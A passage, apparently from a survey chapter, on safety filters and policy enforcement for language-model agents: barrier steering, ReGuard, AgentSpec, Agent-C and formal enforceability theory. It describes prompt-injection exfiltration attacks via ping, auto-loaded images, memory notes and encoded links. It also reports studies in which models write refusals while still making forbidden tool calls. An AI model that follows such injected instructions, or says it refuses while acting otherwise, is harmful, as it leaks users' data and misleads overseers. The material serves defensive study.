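The filter relied on three properties of speed that the symbols in Schneider's automata don't have. Any two speeds have a distance between them, so there is a smallest correction, which preserves as much of the controller's command as possible. A known law of motion also connects the speed to the vehicle's future position. Text has some of these properties, but usually not in a form that a filter can use.

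The distance between two texts is easy to define, for example by counting the characters that differ or comparing the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent them. But a small distance need not mean a small difference in effect. Adding one space to the deletion command `rm -rf /tmp/build` gives `rm -rf /tmp /build`, which deletes the whole folder for temporary files and a second directory. Conversely, two emails with hardly a word in common can disclose the same salary.

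The smallest correction is then of little use. Suppose the office assistant has read a confidential file and proposes an email to an outsider, which R1 forbids. The nearest permitted text might be the same email addressed to a colleague whose address differs by a few letters. That email complies with R1 but goes to somebody who doesn't need it.

Some arguments of a tool call do behave like control inputs. The difference between two payment amounts can be measured, and each transfer changes the running total in a known way. If Ana has received 300 today and the assistant proposes to pay her another 250, the nearest payment that R2 allows is 200. But that amount may still be wrong, since a supplier who is owed 250 may not accept 200.

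Laws of motion are harder still, because the effect of a message depends on the person who reads it. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) made an early case for applying safety filters to AI outputs, and it treats each chatbot utterance as an action. In its example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Advice to take a bowl is harmless in itself, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave, so a filter should change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

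To make that change, the filter must predict what the child might do. Bajcsy and Fisac want safety to hold for any conceivable human behaviour, including suitably pessimistic cases. They acknowledge that engineers don't yet know how much pessimism is appropriate, and that nobody can list by hand every constraint like "no metal in microwaves". Their paper provides a mathematical framework and a research agenda, but leaves building such a filter as an open challenge.

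### Steering a model's internal state

Inside a language model, text does take a continuous form. As the model processes each token, every layer produces a *hidden state*, a long list of numbers that encodes the text so far. Software can measure the distance between hidden states and change them by small amounts. *Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter, BarrierSteer, that works on these numbers while the model generates an answer.

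No engineer can write down which hidden states are safe, so BarrierSteer learns this from examples. Tran and colleagues collected models' responses to harmful requests and used an existing classifier to label each response as safe or unsafe. They gave every token's hidden state the label of the whole response, so even the harmless opening words of an unsafe response were labeled unsafe. They then trained small neural networks to learn several functions $h_1, \dots, h_K$, which should all be at least zero for a safe state, while at least one should be negative for an unsafe state.

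Let $z_t$ be the hidden state at token $t$, taken from one chosen layer. Left alone, the state moves by $z_t - z_{t-1}$ from one token to the next, and BarrierSteer treats this movement as the proposed input. If any learned function is negative at $z_t$, it looks for the nearest movement $u$ that satisfies

$$\nabla h_k(z_t)\cdot u \;\ge\; -\alpha\,h_k(z_t)\qquad\text{for every }k$$

Generation then continues from the corrected state $z_{t-1}+u$. To save time, the default version merges the learned functions into a single smooth function $H$ that is never larger than the smallest of them, so if $H(z) \ge 0$, every $h_k(z) \ge 0$. The law of motion is that the state moves by $u$, which is true at that layer because the software writes the new state itself. It doesn't describe how later layers turn the state into words.

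Tran and colleagues prove that the correction satisfies the barrier condition for $H$ if the learned functions are smooth and a simple local approximation describes how the hidden state moves over one token. Under this approximation, a state inside the learned safe set stays inside, and a state outside moves closer, with its violation shrinking by a factor of at least $e^{\alpha}$ per correction. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.01, so this minimum reduction is only about 1%, and a single correction may not bring the state into the safe set.

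The measured results are much better than that bound suggests. Tran and colleagues tested four models on harmful requests excluded from the training data. They used nine standard methods for getting a model to comply, and then a stronger *adaptive* attack that searches for weaknesses in the defended model. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Model | Standard attacks, without and with BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, without and with BarrierSteer |
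|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

The corrections also take little time, adding 2.4 milliseconds for each token that needs one on Qwen2-1.5B. But even the smallest correction to a hidden state can damage the model's other abilities. Qwen2-1.5B's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 24.9% to 13.0%, although the other three models lost less than two percentage points. Raising $\alpha$ to 1 stopped all the standard attacks on Qwen2-1.5B, but the model then refused 77% of harmless test questions, compared with 28% without BarrierSteer.

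The larger gap is between $H$ and the property people care about. $H$ is a classifier learned from a finite set of examples, and the proof does not show that $H(z) \ge 0$ means the text is harmless. Tran and colleagues say so, and add that later layers can still produce unsafe text from a hidden state the classifier accepts. Agents pose a further difficulty because the labels describe harmful answers, not harmful tool calls. An email with salary totals reads like ordinary business correspondence, and whether it breaks R1 depends on who receives it and what the assistant has already read.

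In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result about a more idealised model. An ordinary barrier condition keeps a toxicity score below its threshold but lets it come arbitrarily close, where a small error could push it over. Their *barrier Lyapunov filter* is designed to keep the score at least a fixed distance below the threshold.

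The filter treats network depth as time, so that a representation moves continuously through the layers. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) explains the basis for this idea. In many networks, each layer adds a change to the previous layer's output, much as a computer solves a differential equation in small steps. Under suitable conditions, a network with enough layers and small enough steps follows the equation as closely as desired, but a particular trained model with a fixed number of layers may not follow it closely.

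In the idealised model, $h$ is the toxicity threshold minus the score of the last token's representation. The input $u$ pushes on the representation of the first token, and the effect reaches the last token through the network. As a result, the push can't set the rate at which $h$ changes. It can only alter that rate over time, as a car's accelerator alters its speed. To maintain a clearance $\varepsilon$, the filter uses a penalty such as

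$$V(h)=\log\frac{h}{h-\varepsilon}$$

which grows without limit as $h$ falls towards $\varepsilon$. The filter picks the input nearest to the proposed one that satisfies a condition on this penalty. Whenever $h$ is below a chosen target $h_c$, which is larger than $\varepsilon$, the condition forces the penalty down towards its value at $h_c$. Singh and colleagues prove that

$$h(t)\;\ge\;\min\{h(0),\,h_c\}\;>\;\varepsilon$$

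The result requires $h$ to start above $\varepsilon$ and not be falling too fast. It holds only while the system stays in a region where pushing the first token still affects the score, and it does not limit the size of the push.

Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated network with two tokens, each represented by a point on a circle. In half of the 150 runs, the margin $h$ never fell below 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter, but the average control effort rose from 0.43 to 24.2. In 1.3% of the runs, $h$ also fell below the clearance of 0.1 that the theorem is supposed to guarantee. The proof assumes that the filter updates continuously, whereas the simulation kept each input constant between updates, as in the earlier vehicle example. Singh and colleagues consider this a plausible cause but haven't confirmed it with shorter intervals. They make no claim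 about deployed language models.

### Judging text by what it causes

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, take a different approach. They don't need a distance between texts, because they define safety by what happens in the world after the agent has acted. An *action map* connects the two:

$$u_t=f_{\mathcal U}(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the true state of the world at step $t$, $a_t$ is the agent's text and $u_t$ is the resulting physical action. For example, if the text is "steer left", $u_t$ could be a turn of one radian per second. The next state depends on $s_t$ and $u_t$, so the text affects it only through the physical action it causes. The model produces its text token by token, but the state of the world doesn't change until the text is complete. Pandya and colleagues therefore treat the complete text as one action in the world.

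They define failure with a margin $\ell(s)$, which measures how far the world is from a failure and is negative once one has happened. For a shopping assistant that must leave its user enough to live on, $\ell$ is the bank balance minus the monthly cost of living. The *value function* then gives the best closest approach to failure that any behaviour could achieve:

$$V(z)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

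Here $z$ is the agent's internal representation of what it has observed and done so far, and $\pi$ is a policy, a way of choosing actions. If $V(z)$ is negative, the agent can't avoid failure. The function $Q(z,a)$ scores a proposed action $a$ by how close the agent would come to failure if it took $a$ now and then acted as safely as possible.

The resulting filter, ReGuard, lets a proposal through if $Q(z,a)$ is positive. Otherwise, it substitutes the action with the highest $Q$, a rule called the *fallback policy*. ReGuard is designed to interfere as rarely as possible. When it does interfere, it replaces the proposal with the action it estimates to be safest, whereas the filters above look for the permitted text nearest to the proposal. ReGuard resembles a shield in this respect, but it uses a learned estimate instead of an exact calculation. Pandya and colleagues obtained the estimate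 by training a small language model through trial and error in simulators, which replace a known law of motion.

They tested ReGuard in three simulated settings.

| Setting | The text | What it causes | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | a letter for right, straight or left | the car steers that way for half a second | hitting an obstacle or leaving the road |
| Shopping | the number of an element on a web page | a click that removes an item from the cart | a cart above $50 at the end |
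| Advising a driver | a sentence of advice | a simulated driver reads it and steers | hitting an obstacle or leaving the road |

In the driving test, ReGuard first controlled the car on its own. It reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparison controller with access to the simulation's exact state succeeded in 85.2%, and GPT-5, with minimum reasoning and no special training, succeeded in 39.5%. ReGuard's judgement of individual proposals was less reliable than these totals suggest. It recognised only 56% of the proposals from which its fallback policy would fail to recover. Pandya and colleagues conclude that it overestimates its ability to recover.

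ReGuard was next used as a filter over three other language models that were driving the car, and it produced the highest success rate with each. It was compared with a classifier that stops the car when it predicts that the next step will cause a failure. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when it intervened, and a real car at speed can't stop instantly. Adding a separately trained recovery policy barely increased the classifier's success rate, because it looked only one step ahead and often raised the alarm too late to recover.

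In the shopping test, the agent had at most five clicks to bring an overfull cart within a $50 budget. ReGuard succeeded with 87.5% of the starting carts, compared with 50% to 62.5% for small models without the training. GPT-4o, a much larger model, matched ReGuard with no special training. The test used only eight starting carts, so the best and worst results differ by three carts.

In the third test, another language model played the driver, and ReGuard gave advice when it classified the driver's intended action as unsafe. The share of successful runs rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. Pandya and colleagues also tested a driver that did the opposite of any advice that didn't sound urgent. With this driver, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%, and ReGuard learned to stress the danger and put the recommended action in capital letters.

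These results show that a filter that reads a text description of the world can learn to prevent failures several steps ahead. They provide much less evidence about open-ended text. In the driving and shopping tests, ReGuard chose from a short list and output a single token, a letter or a number. It wrote full sentences only in the advice test, where its prompt already contained the correct steering action, chosen by another program, and it had only to word the advice persuasively. Pandya and colleagues also offer no formal guarantee of safety, which deep learning systems usually lack.

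The method needs a simulator that predicts outcomes reliably, which Pandya and colleagues list as a limitation. A company could probably build one for its bank balance. For R3, the rule against emailing personal data to outsiders, the margin would have to measure how close a paragraph is to disclosing something personal, and only a judge could estimate that. One of the driving comparisons suggests how much less effective the method could be when it relies on a judge. A recovery policy succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it learned from the decisions of the controller with exact information, but in only 44.4% when it learned from a language model's judgments of whether each action was safe. That model was judging steering, which language models did badly in the same study, so a judge of personal data might well do better.

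## Which outputs of a language model count as actions

In the driving tests, a single letter of text turned the car. An office assistant's output in one turn may contain private reasoning, a reply to the user, a tool call, and a link that the chat program opens automatically. A company that wants to enforce R1 to R3 has to decide which of these its enforcer should check. The table compares four possible answers.

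| What counts as an action | What the enforcer checks | What it misses | What it checks needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | each token, as the model generates it | whether the finished text contains personal data | private reasoning and unfinished drafts |
| Every message | each complete reply | tool calls that the model makes alongside the reply | conversation that affects nothing |
| Every tool call | each request before the harness runs it | links that open automatically, and harmful advice | harmless lookups |
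| Every output with an effect outside the harness | anything that changes or discloses something outside | notes that the harness saves for later | little, if it can predict effects correctly |

### Every token

Tokens look like an ideal unit for classical enforcement. A model's vocabulary is finite and fixed before the run, so tokens can serve as the input symbols of Schneider's automata. Tokens can also be blocked before they appear. At each step the model gives every token a probability, and the software that generates the text can set the probability of any forbidden token to zero before it picks the next one.

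This method can enforce a grammar exactly. Kamath and colleagues define a tool call as an opening marker, a tool's name, a list of arguments and a closing marker, where each argument's value is a number, a string, true or false. After each token, the software rules out any next token that can't lead to a well-formed call. The model then can't complete a malformed call, but it can still produce any well-formed one.

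A grammar can also include some limits on arguments. Suppose Ana has received 300 today, so R2 allows her 200 more, and the model writes amounts in whole numbers, one digit at a time. It has produced `transfer("ana", 25`. Another digit would make the amount at least 250, so the software forbids it. The model has to end the number there, and the assistant pays Ana 25. This satisfies R2, but if the model was about to write 250, the constraint has caused a payment that nobody wanted. An enforcer that waits for the complete call can reject the 250 and tell the model why.

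R3 can't be restated as a ban on particular tokens, because every digit of Ana's salary also occurs in invoice numbers, and every word of a medical diagnosis also occurs in harmless emails. A judge could read the unfinished email after each token, but a 400-token email would then need 400 judgments, nearly all of them on incomplete text. The words "Ana's salary is" might continue with a figure or with "a matter for Ana". The extra judgments add no protection, because no part of the email leaves the company until the harness runs the finished call.

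Rules about where data came from have a similar problem. The enforcer attaches a label, such as "confidential", to each piece of text and tracks the labels through the run. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that token boundaries alone don't show which stretches of text should share a label. It suggests using larger existing units, such as whole messages or all the text from one website.

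Agent-C intervenes during generation, but it applies its policy to complete tool calls, not single tokens. It has the model generate the tool's name and then the arguments one by one. If an argument has the wrong type, such as text where the tool expects a number, Agent-C discards it and has the model regenerate it. Once the call is complete, Agent-C uses a logic solver to check whether the trace, with this call added, complies with the policy.

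Commercial providers don't reveal the probability of every possible next token, so Agent-C has to check their models' finished tool calls and prompt the model again if a call breaks a rule. Kamath and colleagues guarantee compliance either way. Access to these probabilities reduces the work of enforcement, because the model can redo part of a call without starting over, but the rules are still about calls.

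### Every message

A message here means a complete piece of text that the model addresses to a reader. Developers have mostly used messages as the unit for safety training and testing, judging whether the model's reply is harmful or refuses a harmful request. Messages suit R3 better than tokens do, because a judge can read the whole text. However, the enforcer also has to read a lot of harmless conversation. For example, if the assistant tells an employee a salary total, it breaks neither R1 nor R3, because nothing has gone to an outsider.

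The larger problem is that a model can refuse in its reply and still make the forbidden call. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often this happens in six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They gave the models simulated jobs in six fields: drug trials, finance, education, human resources, law and computer infrastructure. Each job came with four or five mock tools, whose data included planted personal details. In every field, seven scenarios contained a forbidden request. One made the request directly, while others used tricks such as impersonating a senior official or inventing an emergency. Two control scenarios involved requests only for permitted data.

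The models worked under three sets of standing instructions. The first was neutral and told them to use their tools to help the user. The second added a warning to check that each action was authorised before making the call, and the third urged them to call tools proactively. Cartagena and Teixeira also varied the wording of the request and whether an enforcer was absent, silently monitored calls, or blocked forbidden ones. They ran each combination three times and obtained 17,420 usable runs, 13,533 of them with forbidden requests.

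The evaluation scored each run's final reply and its tool calls separately. The reply, which came after all tool calls, counted as a refusal if it matched a pattern such as "I cannot" and contained none of the planted details. A fixed function checked the tool name in each call and, in two fields, the arguments as well. It recorded any forbidden call the model attempted, even if the enforcer blocked it. A run showed a "gap" if it contained both a refusal and a forbidden call.

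The scoring seems reasonably reliable. A language model agreed with 97.1% of the refusal labels in a sample, and most disagreements were refusals that the patterns had missed, so the true gap rates may be slightly higher. The function that scored calls wrongly flagged 3.8% of the control runs, but 14.2% for DeepSeek.

All six models showed gaps. These are the results with neutral instructions, as percentages of the runs with forbidden requests, except in the last column:

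| Model | Refused but made a forbidden call | Made no forbidden call | Made no call at all | Made no forbidden call, among runs with at least one call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 | 80 | 74 | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 31 | 22 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4 | 33 | 21 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 21 | 7 | 14 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 8 | 30 | 19 | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 | 7 | 23 | 14 | 11 |

The safety instructions lowered the gap rate for four of the models, but 219 cases remained across all six. In 167 of these, the model made exactly one forbidden call.

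The first column understates how unreliable a refusal is, because it includes runs in which the model never refused. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3%. The rate was 7.2% for Claude and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models. In some of GPT-5.2's runs, the reply replaced personal details with "redacted" but the tool call contained the real values, so an enforcer that read only the replies would have approved those runs.

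The table also shows why Cartagena and Teixeira warn against ranking the models by how rarely they made forbidden calls. Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of its runs, far more than the other models, but in 74% of its runs it made no calls at all. Among runs with at least one call, 24% of Claude's had no forbidden call, compared with 11% to 15% for the others. DeepSeek made fewer forbidden calls when the instructions encouraged tool use, but it also made fewer calls overall. A low gap rate can also mislead, because a model that never refuses can't have a gap.

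The scored reply comes after the calls, so a model may have fetched the data, recognised that it was private and declined to pass it on. Cartagena and Teixeira still count this as a violation because the query has already reached the data source. It would not be a violation under R1, which permits the read.

A model that calls a tool for a harmful request and also refuses the request has not always changed its mind after seeing the result. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven small open-weight models harmful requests, each with a web address and a tool that fetches the page. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also wrote a refusal in the same turn, before it had seen the page.

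*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared separate runs of matching requests with and without tools. Five open-weight models made unsafe tool calls on between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests that they refused in ordinary chat, depending on the model. The model with the lowest rate, Command R 7B, called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

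They also looked for a cause inside the models and found, in each one, a direction in the hidden states that they associate with refusal. In four of the five models, the signal along this direction was weaker when tools were available. Restoring the signal to its level in chat reversed 90% of one model's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of the others'. In most of these reversals, the model called no tool at all. Of the calls the models still made, at least 80% were unsafe. Whatever stops a model from writing harmful text therefore seems to only partly control its tool calls.

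A message-based enforcer could also read the calls as part of the conversation. *Guard models*, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe, can work this way. In an example from *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026), a user asks an agent to review an invoice, but the agent pays it instead. The supplier and amount are correct, so no single message looks harmful.

In one study, three open-weight guard models scored pairs of recorded runs with identical messages and an identical final call. The runs differed only in the definition of the tool that the agent called, which lacked some information in the unsafe run. The guards' scores identified the unsafe run no better than chance, but they identified it in more than 70% of pairs that differed in openly harmful content. A simple classifier could still distinguish the runs in the original pairs using the guards' hidden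 states. A guard model trained on harmful messages is therefore a poor substitute for a check designed for tool calls.

### Every tool call

A tool call is a natural unit for an enforcer because the harness acts on the call, whatever the reply promises. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, built a rule language around this unit. Their opening example is an assistant that has to send $100 to Bob. The user's son is called Bob, but so might a new colleague be, so the user wants to confirm any payment to someone outside the family:

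```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The *trigger* is the event that activates the rule, here a proposal to transfer money. The *check* is a condition, or *predicate*, in which the exclamation mark means "not". If the recipient isn't a family member, the *enforce* line pauses the agent and prompts the user to decide. Otherwise the payment goes ahead.

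AgentSpec can intervene before a tool runs, after it returns a result, or when the agent finishes. Each predicate is an ordinary Python function that receives the user's request and the record of the run so far. When every predicate in a rule is true, AgentSpec can ask the user, stop the agent, run a fixed action, or have the model reconsider. R2 is easy to write in this form. Its trigger would be `transfer`, its predicate would add up the recipient's payments for the day, and its response would be to stop the agent.

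Wang and colleagues tested the language on agents that write code, operate a simulated household robot and drive a simulated car. The coding agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run 422 programs. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if we leave out two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the flaw in question. When the researchers reviewed the flagged programs, they allowed 58 of them, about one in six, as harmless.

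For the household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories. One rule stops the robot from pouring a liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, so it can pour water on a houseplant but not on a laptop. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In the driving tests, the car obeyed the traffic rules in all eight scenarios. Evaluating the predicates took 1 to 3 milliseconds, in runs that lasted 10 to 25 seconds on average.

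Wang and colleagues wrote the coding rules by hand from the benchmark's own descriptions of its risks, so the results are better evidence that the language can express suitable rules than that those rules would catch unforeseen risks. Rules that OpenAI's o1 model wrote from a few examples caught 87% of the risky code. The model also wrote rules for the robot, one of which banned all pouring.

Kamath and colleagues later compared enforcers using open-weight models on customer service tasks. The agents followed the rules 37.8% of the time with no enforcer, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Kamath and colleagues developed Agent-C themselves, but they do identify a relevant difference between the systems. Agent-C's rules can refer to data that the tools hold, such as which customer an order belongs to, which they say monitors like AgentSpec don't support. Both systems treat the tool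 call as the action, so the choice of what counts as an action doesn't by itself determine how well an enforcer works.

A call can still be too large a unit. In the coding tests, each call to the Python interpreter contained a whole program, so the predicates had to search the source code for signs of danger, such as a web address missing from an approved list. Some harm also involves no call. In the tests by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral-7B called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, by far the lowest rate of the seven models. But it answered another 59.5% harmfully from its own knowledge, which gave it the third-highest rate of harmful answers overall. An enforcer that checked only tool calls would have had nothing to check in most of those runs.

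The enforcer has to check every call, even those that only read, so it will check many harmless ones, such as a request to read the lunch menu. Opening a confidential file changes nothing on the disk, but an enforcer that ignored the read would later approve an email to an outsider in violation of R1.

What an agent reads can also shape what it writes. Nawal and colleagues found that when a model fetched the page for a harmful request, it gave a harmful answer 74.5% of the time, averaged over their seven models. The page may not have caused all of these answers, since a model that fetches it may be more likely to give a harmful answer anyway. But an enforcer can act on the fetch before the model has read the page.

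A command that appears only to look something up can disclose information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code that used `ping`, a command that tests whether another computer is reachable. Instructions hidden in a code file told the agent to read secrets, such as passwords for online services, and include them in the address it gave to `ping`. Claude Code asked for the user's approval before many network commands but not before this one. `ping` had to look up the address to find the computer, and the lookup sent the secrets to the attacker's server.

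### Every output with an effect outside the harness

The last definition classifies an output by what it does, regardless of its form. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* comes close to this with its *action boundary*, meaning all the interfaces through which an agent reaches protected resources. These include files, commands, the network and stored data. An enforcer at this boundary wouldn't need to check private reasoning or small talk. The paper also doesn't count a forbidden action as a violation if the enforcer blocks it in time, whereas Cartagena and Teixeira count every attempt. Counting attempts is a better way to measure a model's behaviour, but an enforcer's job is to prevent the effects.

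To do that job, the enforcer has to know which outputs will have effects, and a reply can have an effect without any tool call. A reply can include an image by giving its web address, and some chat programs fetch the image as soon as they display the reply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a 2024 attack on ChatGPT's Mac app that exploited this. The app displayed an invisible image whose address contained the user's data, and fetching the image sent that data to the attacker. If the office assistant wrote such a reply after reading a salary file, it would defeat R1 with no `send_email` call in the trace.

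The same reply would send nothing if the chat program displayed it as plain text. Whether it counts as an action therefore depends on software that the model doesn't control and may have no information about. The company can still enforce R1 by letting the chat program load images only from approved servers, or by checking every address before the reply appears. Either method has to cover replies, which an enforcer limited to tool calls wouldn't check.

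The attack on ChatGPT also shows a weakness in the phrase "outside the harness". The attacker placed instructions in a document or on a website, and ChatGPT saved them with its memory feature, which stores notes for later conversations. Saving the note changed only the app's own records, but it caused the app to keep leaking the user's later conversations. An enforcer that waited for an outside effect would have missed the best moment to intervene. The action boundary in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* handles this case better because it includes updates to stored data.

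Advice is harder to classify, because it affects the world only if a person acts on it. Suppose the assistant reads a confidential file and suggests that an employee forward it to an accountant at another firm, and the employee does. The assistant has complied with R1 because it sent nothing outside the company itself, but the file has still left. If effects through people count, almost every reply is an action, and the enforcer must predict what each reader will do, as in the filter Bajcsy and Fisac proposed. If they don't count, the assistant can get around R1 by asking someone else to send the file.

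A 2024 attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant falls between advice and a direct effect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a hidden instruction in an incoming message made Copilot collect private data and encode it in an innocent-looking link. The data was sent only when the user clicked the link, but the user had no way of seeing what the click would send.

The enforcer can treat a link as an action by the assistant, because software can inspect the address for hidden data before anyone clicks. It can't treat a suggestion to forward a file the same way, but the employee at least knows what they are sending, and the company can apply its ordinary rules for staff. Dangerous advice that the reader has no reason to doubt, such as a suggestion to heat food in a metal bowl, still needs a judge that reads the message.

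## Tool calls with unlimited arguments and rules that need judgement

The automaton for R1 needed only four symbols, because it sorted every email into "internal" or "outside" and ignored the rest. The office assistant has only four tools, but its possible actions are unlimited, because `send_email(to, body)` accepts any address and any text, and `transfer(to, amount)` accepts any recipient and any sum.

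Classical enforcement can handle an infinite set of actions. Schneider allowed infinitely many symbols as long as a program could test each one, and a program can compare any two names or add any two amounts. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) gives the example of a data protection rule that an app may use a person's data for some purpose only if that person has already consented. The rule covers every app, person and purpose. An enforcer applies it by searching its log for the matching consent and preventing the use if it finds none.

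R3 is harder, because no program can reliably test whether a paragraph contains personal data. Ray treats the two problems separately. In one part of the theory, Ray assumes every test gives the right answer and works out which rules an enforcer can then guarantee. In another part, Ray replaces the perfect test with a fallible judge.

### What an enforcer can guarantee when every test is reliable

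Ray writes an action as a tool name together with its data:

$$a=(\sigma,\bar d),\qquad \sigma\in\Sigma,\quad \bar d\in\mathcal D^{k}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the finite list of tool names, $\mathcal D$ is a possibly infinite set of values, and $k$ is the number of arguments the tool takes.

The enforcer is a *register automaton*. Like Schneider's automaton, it has a finite set of control states, but it also has registers that store values such as an account name, and counters that store running totals. It can apply a fixed set of tests $\mathcal T$ to this data. It also receives answers to a fixed list $\Pi$ of yes-or-no questions, such as "does this text contain personal data?", and we assume for now that these answers are always right.

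For a policy $P$, let $\text{Good}(P)$ be the set of finite traces that contain no irreparable violation. Let $\text{RA}[\mathcal T;\Pi]$ be the collection of all sets of traces that such automata can recognise. Ray proved that, if $P$ permits at least one trace,

$$P \text{ is enforceable}\iff P \text{ is a safety property and } \text{Good}(P)\in \text{RA}[\mathcal T;\Pi]$$

A rule is enforceable if a single enforcer can be both sound and transparent for it, in Ray's strict step-by-step sense. This is possible exactly when every violation happens at a definite point and the automaton has enough memory and the right tests to recognise that point.

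To show that these conditions are sufficient, Ray builds an enforcer that runs the automaton alongside the agent and blocks any proposal that would take the automaton into a bad state. The enforcer is sound because a trace can break a safety property only through an irreparable violation, and the enforcer blocks the action that would cause one. It is also transparent because a compliant trace never contains such an action.

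To show that the conditions are necessary, suppose an enforcer works for a policy that isn't a safety property. Then some infinite trace $x$ breaks the policy, although every finite beginning of $x$ is also the beginning of a compliant trace. Suppose the agent proposes the actions of $x$ one at a time. At each step, the actions proposed so far could still begin a compliant trace, so transparency requires the enforcer to allow the latest one. The enforcer therefore allows all of $x$, which makes it unsound. This contradicts the assumption that it works, so the policy must be a safety property.

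The enforcer also provides the automaton that the theorem requires. It passes a finite trace unchanged exactly when the trace is good, so its states, registers and counters recognise $\text{Good}(P)$.

Suppose the company requires the assistant to confirm every payment eventually. As with the ledger entries, an edit automaton could hold each payment until the confirmation arrived, but Ray's enforcer has to decide at once. It must allow the payment, because the trace `pay`, `confirm` complies, and it can't take the money back if the assistant never confirms. Ray's enforcer can therefore enforce strictly fewer policies than an edit automaton.

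Letting the enforcer replace an action or decide at random doesn't help, because Ray proved that it would still be limited to safety properties. The company could instead adopt a related safety rule, for example that the assistant may not make another payment until it has confirmed the last one. An enforcer can guarantee this rule, which leaves at most one payment unconfirmed.

### Running totals for any number of recipients

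A few registers aren't enough to enforce R2, because the assistant may pay any number of people and registers can't add. Ray therefore gives the automaton one counter for each combination of recipient and day. Every counter starts at zero, and the enforcer creates one only when it is first needed. A transfer of $v$ to recipient $k$ on day $w$ goes through if

$$s_{k,w}+v\le 500$$

where $s_{k,w}$ is the total so far. Suppose the assistant proposes three transfers of 200 to Ana on Monday, followed by one to Ben and another to Ana on Tuesday:

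| Proposed transfer | Total so far | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to Ana, Monday | 0 | 200 | allow |
| 200 to Ana, Monday | 200 | 400 | allow |
| 200 to Ana, Monday | 400 | 600 | block |
| 200 to Ben, Monday | 0 | 200 | allow |
| 200 to Ana, Tuesday | 0 | 200 | allow |

After the blocked transfer, Ana's Monday total stays at 400, because no money has moved. The assistant could still pay her 100 that day.

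Each new day creates a new counter, so the enforcer never has to reset one at midnight. But the date has to come from a trusted clock, because a model that could write the date into the call could get a new allowance at any time. The enforcer also has to recognise when two accounts belong to the same recipient. If the company's software treats Ana's two accounts as two people, she can receive 1,000 in a day without any counter passing 500.

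Memory use grows with the number of recipients, but each transfer takes little work. If the counters are kept in a sorted index, the time to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. Unlimited recipients and amounts therefore do not prevent exact enforcement of R2.

### Which rules software can analyse in advance

Before deploying a set of rules, a company might want to know whether each rule can ever block anything. A rule with a mistake in it may never apply, and people would wrongly believe it offers protection. Ray proved that no program can answer this question for every rule in a sufficiently expressive language. A language is expressive enough if it has two counters that can go up and down and a test for whether a counter is zero.

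The proof relies on the Minsky machine, a kind of computer that has only two such counters but can run any program. Ray turns the machine's program into a rule that reaches its bad state exactly when the program halts. A tool that could determine whether the rule ever blocks anything could also decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible. An enforcer could still apply the rule while an agent runs, because it only has to compute one step at a time.

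Ray also describes a more limited language in which software can always find the answer. Its counters can only go up, each rule compares a counter with a fixed number, and a transfer to one recipient can't affect another recipient's counter. These limits make the analysis finite. Once a total has passed 500, its exact value no longer matters, so an analyser can treat 501 and 5,000 as the same state. If any trace takes some recipient over the limit, a trace with only that recipient does too, so the analyser needs to examine only one recipient. The analysis needs modest memory, though it can take a long time for complicated rules.

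| Rule | Does the limited language allow it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At most 500 to each recipient in a day | yes | totals only rise, and the limit is fixed |
| No email after the user withdraws permission | yes | one yes-or-no value is enough |
| Only the person who logged in may open the record | yes | the automaton compares a stored name |
| As the first rule, but refunds reduce the total | no | totals can fall |
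| Ana may never receive more than Ben | no | the rule compares two totals |

The limited language covers most ordinary caps and quotas. A company whose rule must account for refunds can still enforce it, but Ray's method no longer guarantees that software can find a mistake in the rule beforehand.

Other rule languages have different limits on what can be enforced. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* uses a tool called WhyEnf for the data protection rules. WhyEnf checks whether a formula belongs to a class known to be enforceable, and it can enforce every formula that passes.

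### Judges make two kinds of error

For R3, the recipient's address is easy to check, but the body of the email needs a judge. In Ray's model, the judge gives each proposal a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the enforcer blocks the proposal if the score reaches a threshold $\theta$. Two error rates describe the result:

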